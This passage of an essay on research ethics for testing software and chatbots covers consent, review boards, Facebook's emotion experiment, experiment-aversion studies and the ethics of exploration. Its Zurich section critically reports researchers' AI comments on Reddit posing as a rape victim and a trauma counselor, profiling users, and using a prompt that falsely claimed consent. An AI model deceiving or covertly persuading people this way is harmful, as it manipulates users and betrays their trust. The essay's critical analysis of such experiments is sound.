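After a faulty version has run, the developer can sometimes limit the damage by warning people or correcting bad advice, but it has to know who encountered that version. The Oralytics team saved the algorithm's versions, the information behind each decision and the probability of each action, mainly so that researchers could reproduce the results. Similar records would let a company trace the people affected by a bad checkpoint, even if it had replaced that checkpoint within hours.

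## What are participants owed?

The duties of researchers in universities and hospitals begin before a trial starts, because participants normally decide beforehand whether to take part.

### The principles, and whom they bind

Research ethics rests on a few principles that apply to a chatbot as well as to a drug:

- *Informed consent*: people agree freely, after learning what the study involves and what could go wrong.
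- *Reasonable risk*: the possible harm is justified by what participants and society may gain, and researchers reduce it where they can.
- *Fair selection*: researchers do not put the risk on whoever is easiest to recruit or least able to refuse.
- *Freedom to withdraw*: participants can leave at any time without a penalty.
- *Independent review*: a committee with no stake in the project examines the plan before it starts. American universities call this committee an institutional review board.

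The University of Zurich's *Wegleitung für Ethik-Anträge an die Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät* (2025), a guide for researchers applying to one of its ethics committees, says that participants in an online study must click on a statement of consent, and that simply carrying on does not count. If researchers deceive people, they must explain the deception as soon as they have collected the data. If they collect data covertly, they also need each person's written consent before using the data. The committee recommends insurance for participants even when the risk of harm is slight. A chatbot's terms of service fall well short of these standards, since users accept them once, before anyone knows what the company will later try.

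Researchers can sometimes run a study without participants' consent. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the Geneva bioethicist Samia Hurst says she would check that the risk is no greater than in daily life, that no other method can answer the question, and that the knowledge gained would justify waiving consent. Researchers must then tell participants as soon as possible and let them remove their data.

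In the United States, the main federal rules, called the *Common Rule*, apply to research that a federal agency conducts or pays for. Similar rules cover trials of new drugs and medical devices. Relias Media's *Social Media Study Faces Storm* explains that neither set of rules applied when Facebook experimented on its users, because the company received no federal research money and was not seeking approval for a medical product. Most companies that test software are in the same position. The Common Rule also defines research as a systematic investigation meant to produce generalizable knowledge, so a test that only helps a company choose between two versions may not qualify.

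Consumer and privacy law still apply, but neither normally requires a committee to review a product test. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* notes that people in A/B tests on social media are not asked for consent and rarely know about the test. It describes the risk as usually minimal because most such tests compare messages or formats.

### Facebook's emotion experiment

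In January 2012, Facebook changed what 689,003 people saw in their News Feed, the page that shows friends' posts, to test whether emotions spread through text. Adam Kramer of Facebook published the results in the journal PNAS in June 2014 with Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, who were both at Cornell University during the experiment. The paper now carries an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* by Verma, the journal's editor-in-chief.

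For a week, the experiment withheld some positive posts from one group and some negative posts from another. Software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one positive or negative word. Each time a user loaded the page, each post of the targeted kind had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out, depending on the user's ID number. Two control groups had a similar share of posts left out at random. The hidden posts remained on friends' own pages, and private messages were unaffected.

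When people saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. Seeing fewer negative posts had the opposite effect. About 620,000 people posted during the week, and they wrote 122 million words, or about 200 each. The 0.1-point drop is therefore roughly one fewer positive word for every five people.

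Such a small average effect is somewhat reassuring, but a few people who were already depressed could have been affected much more. The researchers counted words and did not ask anyone how they felt. The only inclusion condition the paper mentions is using Facebook in English, so some participants may have been minors.

Kramer and his coauthors wrote that users gave informed consent by accepting Facebook's Data Use Policy when they opened an account. But the version in force during the experiment did not mention research, according to *In re: Facebook (Psychological Study)*, a page by the American privacy group EPIC. Facebook added the word four months later. *Facebook added 'research' clause to user agreement 4 months after experiments began* (Vincent, 2014) quotes the company's reply that it had always asked permission to use people's information to improve its services, whether or not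 the policy used the word "research".

Independent review failed too, because no outside committee weighed the risk to users. *Parsing The Facebook Study's Authorship and Review* (2014) compares the public statements. Cornell's review board decided that it did not need to assess the study, because Facebook had run the experiment and Hancock had seen only the results. Yet the published study credits both Hancock and Guillory with helping to design the research. Susan Fiske, who edited the study for PNAS, understood that Cornell's board had approved it and chose not to second-guess the board, which by Cornell's account had only decided that no review was required.

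PNAS did not retract the paper. Verma wrote that Facebook had no obligation to follow the Common Rule, but that its methods may not have been fully consistent with obtaining informed consent and letting participants opt out. EPIC complained to the Federal Trade Commission. Kramer said Facebook was improving its internal review.

In a letter to *Nature*, the bioethicist Michelle Meyer and 32 other ethicists defended the experiment, calling it controversial but "not an egregious breach of either ethics or law". They argued that nobody gains if companies may study users for profit but get punished for publishing what they learn. Their worry about secrecy is reasonable, since a company that doesn't publish a test avoids most of this scrutiny. But that is a reason to review unpublished tests as well, and it does not show that the users consented.

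### Undisclosed AI on Reddit

The University of Zurich case involved more deception. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers used AI-written comments to argue with people on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million members. Members post an opinion, invite others to challenge it, and award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind. The forum bans undisclosed AI content.

*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' summary, describes a system that randomly assigned each new post one of three kinds of reply. Language models wrote 16 candidate replies, another model picked the best in a knockout tournament, and the system posted the winner after a delay of at least ten minutes. For personalized replies, a model first guessed the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments. A researcher checked every comment for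 harmful content.

| Type of reply | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized | 18% | 13–25% |
| Based on the post alone | 17% | 12–23% |
| From a model trained on earlier successful comments | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human comments | 3% | 2–3% |

The system replied to 1,061 posts, but the researchers dropped those that were later deleted, which left 478. If the replies affected which posts were deleted, the rates could be misleading. A delta also doesn't show that the person still held the new opinion a week later. The profiling was probably the most intrusive part of the study, and it brought no detectable benefit over replies based on the post alone.

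The deception went well beyond leaving out an AI label. The forum's moderators report in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (CMV Mod Team, 2025) that one account posed as a rape victim, another as a trauma counselor and another as a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reproduces the profiling model's prompt, which falsely stated that the users had given informed consent. The age categories started at 18, so the model could not have marked anyone as a minor.

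Ho (2025) reports in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* that the researchers defended the secrecy by arguing that people who know about an experiment don't behave like people facing a real manipulator. The moderators answered that OpenAI had studied persuasion with a downloaded copy of the forum's posts, without experimenting on anyone. Old posts can't show whether a new reply would change its reader's mind, but that limitation doesn't justify a fake trauma counselor. Hurst thinks this persona probably kept the study from counting as low-risk, though she admits that a committee might not have foreseen it.

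A committee reviewed the project, called it exceptionally challenging, and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. But its assessments were only recommendations. Switzerland's law on human research covers disease and the workings of the body, so it usually doesn't apply to studies that collect only behavioral data. Similarly, the Common Rule usually doesn't apply to studies by American companies.

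The design also changed after the review. The moderators say the researchers had permission to test arguments based on people's values, then switched to personalized ones without consulting the committee. The researchers had mentioned a rule that lets them submit one application for a group of studies before settling all the details. The University of Zurich's guide of September 2025 still contains such a rule. One application can cover up to four years of studies, and a change needs a new application only if it turns a "no" on the ethics checklist into a "yes", which the researchers judge for themselves. This arrangement is a poor fit for AI experiments because a new prompt can change an AI from an ordinary debater into one that claims to be a rape victim.

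The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, and the moderators told the forum on April 26. The university first defended publication. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes the university's view that the study gave important insights and posed minimal risks. The principal investigator received a formal warning. Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands, and the researchers then decided not to publish. The university promised stricter review and coordination with online communities before future experiments, but its September guide does not mention such communities.

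Hurst compares the moderators to a school's administration, which researchers ask before they approach any pupils. The moderators had helped researchers before and said they were glad to do so when asked, but they would have refused this time. The harm to a forum can also outlast the experiment, because people who came to argue with other people may stop trusting that they are talking to people.

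### Do people object to experiments as such?

Companies often change a product for everyone without testing the change, and few people call that an experiment. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies with 5,873 people. Each person judged one of three decisions: giving everyone policy A, giving everyone policy B, or randomly assigning people to A or B to find out which was better. In one scenario, the policies were bonuses and extra vacation days for teachers. People often approved of giving everyone either policy but disapproved of the experiment, even when there was no reason to prefer A to B.

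Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, offer a simpler explanation. Suppose 5% of people object to bonuses and a different 5% object to vacation days. An experiment with both will bother 10%, even if nobody minds experiments. The experiment should therefore be compared with the option each person likes least. Each participant in the 2019 studies had rated only one decision, so Dietvorst and colleagues paired ratings of the two options from different people. They set the correlation between the paired ratings to 0.33, the value they had measured in a new sample of 99 people. When seven of the nine scenarios were pooled, experiments scored 3.48 on average and the worse option 3.44, so the aversion disappeared.

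They had other objections to the remaining two scenarios. In one, a hospital director could remind doctors of safety rules with posters or badges. The experiment was the only version in which the director knew about both and withheld one from some doctors, which might lead to deaths.

Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) responded in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments* with five studies in which the same people judged both policies and the experiment comparing them. They found that people can object to an experiment while approving of both policies. This answers the statistical criticism, but not every criticism of the scenarios.

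Researchers later disagreed about how widely the effect occurs. Mazar and colleagues reproduced it when they repeated an original study, but mostly failed to find it in six studies with altered scenarios. They concluded that it was neither general nor robust. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, reply that the altered studies changed many things at once, including the number of questions, and that some measures in those studies did show the effect. Some people evidently dislike experiments as such, but how many probably depends on what they are told.

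The Facebook and Reddit cases fit the explanation by Dietvorst and colleagues fairly well. People were angry that Facebook had hidden friends' happy posts and that a machine had posed as a rape victim on Reddit. They would hardly have been less angry if everyone had received the same treatment.

### When a test is better than a launch

An untested launch can still be worse than a test. Suppose a product has a million users and its current reply satisfies 70% of them. A new reply is equally likely to satisfy 60% or 80%. If the company gives it to everyone, there is a 50% chance that 100,000 more people will be dissatisfied. If the company first runs the earlier A/B test, with 350 people in each group, a bad reply leaves only about 35 more people dissatisfied. Keeping whichever reply did better is then the right choice more than 99% of the time.

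A company that launches a new version to everyone at once also has no comparison group, so it can't easily tell whether the new version caused any harm that follows. In a 2019 talk, Meyer argued that organizations such as health systems, businesses and schools often have an ethical obligation to experiment, because they control the practices they impose on people.

This argument works best when the company would launch the new version anyway and has no good reason to think it is worse. Facebook was already filtering and reordering posts, so its experiment was at least close to its ordinary business. The Zurich researchers can't use the argument, because without their study nobody was going to put a fake trauma counselor on the forum. A company also usually has other options, such as keeping the old version or asking for volunteers.

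Random assignment can itself cause harm. *Towards ethical good practice in cash transfer trials and their evaluation* describes trials in Kenya and South Africa that gave money to randomly chosen people. Some of those who got nothing thought this was unfair, and such divisions can cause resentment and even conflict. The risk is probably greater among pupils in the same class, who know what their classmates received, than among a chatbot's users, who seldom know what others received.

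People don't need a consistent reason to refuse. A patient may turn down a trial because of a mistaken belief about randomization, and the doctor still has to accept the answer. Rethinking Clinical Trials suggests telling patients that nobody knows whether A or B is better and asking if they would help find out. This lets doctors and patients discuss any reluctance openly, whereas a secret test would avoid that discussion.

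### Who bears the cost of exploration

Algorithms that learn as they go usually explore most at the start. With the shrinking rate of exploration from the earlier example, $1/\sqrt{t}$ for person $t$, the expected number of exploratory actions among the first $n$ people is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{1}{\sqrt t} \approx 2\sqrt n - 1.5.$$

Among 10,000 people this comes to about 199 exploratory actions, and the first 2,500 people receive about 99 of them. A quarter of the participants therefore receive half of the exploratory actions, while later participants get most of the benefit. Exploring at a constant rate of 5% would spread the burden evenly, but 500 people would receive an exploratory action instead of 199. Fairness between early and later participants can thus conflict with keeping the total harm low.

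Regular users of a product may accept the risk of going early in a test because they take turns. They benefit from what earlier users went through, and in the next test they may be among the later ones. A company can make this fairer by drawing a new random group for every test. But taking turns doesn't help a patient who is treated once, a pupil who learns fractions once, or anyone who suffers a permanent injury.

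Minors need more protection because they may not understand what they are agreeing to. Under Zurich's guide, researchers must inform children up to age ten in words suited to them, and the parents sign. From 11 to 14, both the child and the parents sign. From 14, adolescents receive the same written information as their parents, and those able to judge for themselves can join a minimal-risk study without parental consent. Products rarely make such distinctions, although BlenderBot 3 admitted only adults.

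Excluding minors from a trial doesn't stop them from using the finished product. If a company tests a chatbot only on adults, the first teenagers to use it will do so with nobody watching for the effects. The same is true of people with a mental illness if they are excluded. A small, closely supervised study with suitable consent may protect both groups better than exclusion, provided the policy has already done well with less vulnerable people.

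Paid raters bear a different burden, because developers often hire them to read what nobody else should see. During OpenAI's reversed-sign bug, raters had to judge sexually explicit text while the researchers slept. Anthropic gave raters a real choice by warning them about disturbing work and offering ordinary conversations instead. Raters are less free to choose if stopping early loses them the day's pay, so developers should pay for their time whether or not they finish. Better filters can reduce the burden, but someone usually has to label the examples that train them.

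### Consent to data use and consent to an untested policy

Opting out of training doesn't keep a person from receiving an untested policy, so the two call for separate consent:

| | Use of data | Experimental policy |
|---|---|---|
| What the person accepts | The company may store responses and learn from them | The company may try a version whose effects it doesn't yet know |
| If the person refuses | The responses stay out of training | The person gets the baseline policy |
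| If the person withdraws later | The company deletes any records it can still identify | The company switches the person back, but can't undo what has happened |

The dispute over Facebook's use of the word "research" mostly missed this distinction. The clause Facebook added in May 2012 allowed it to use information for research. Even if that clause had been in force in January, it would not have covered hiding friends' posts to see how people reacted.

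Withdrawing data also has limits. Under Zurich's rules, participants can have their data deleted only until researchers have permanently removed everything that links it to them. Researchers must keep the raw data behind a publication for at least ten years, so participants can only demand that it be anonymized. Withdrawal is harder once a company has trained a model on someone's messages, because deleting the messages doesn't remove what the model learned from them.

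A product could let users opt in to experimental policies through a setting that is off by default. The setting would need to explain what the company is testing, what might go wrong and how to return to the baseline policy. A large company would still find enough people for most tests. If only 2% of a million users agreed, it would have 20,000 volunteers, more than the roughly 16,800 needed to detect a fall in satisfaction from 70% to 68%. It could randomly assign volunteers to the experimental or baseline policy, which would make the comparison fair among them. But volunteers may be more confident or more skeptical than other users, so the result might not hold for everyone. A group of 20,000 is also too small to rule out rare harms.

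Researchers can ask for consent without revealing which treatment each person will get. Patients in drug trials commonly agree to receive either a drug or a placebo without knowing which. Users could likewise agree to a month in which some replies come from a version under test. This would not satisfy the Zurich researchers, who wanted people to be unaware of any attempt to persuade them. A commenter on Retraction Watch's article, drawing on the ethicist Sissela Bok, suggested that the researchers could at least have asked the forum's members whether they would accept deceptive research of that general kind. The commenter expected most of them to refuse, but pointed out that this was no excuse for not asking.
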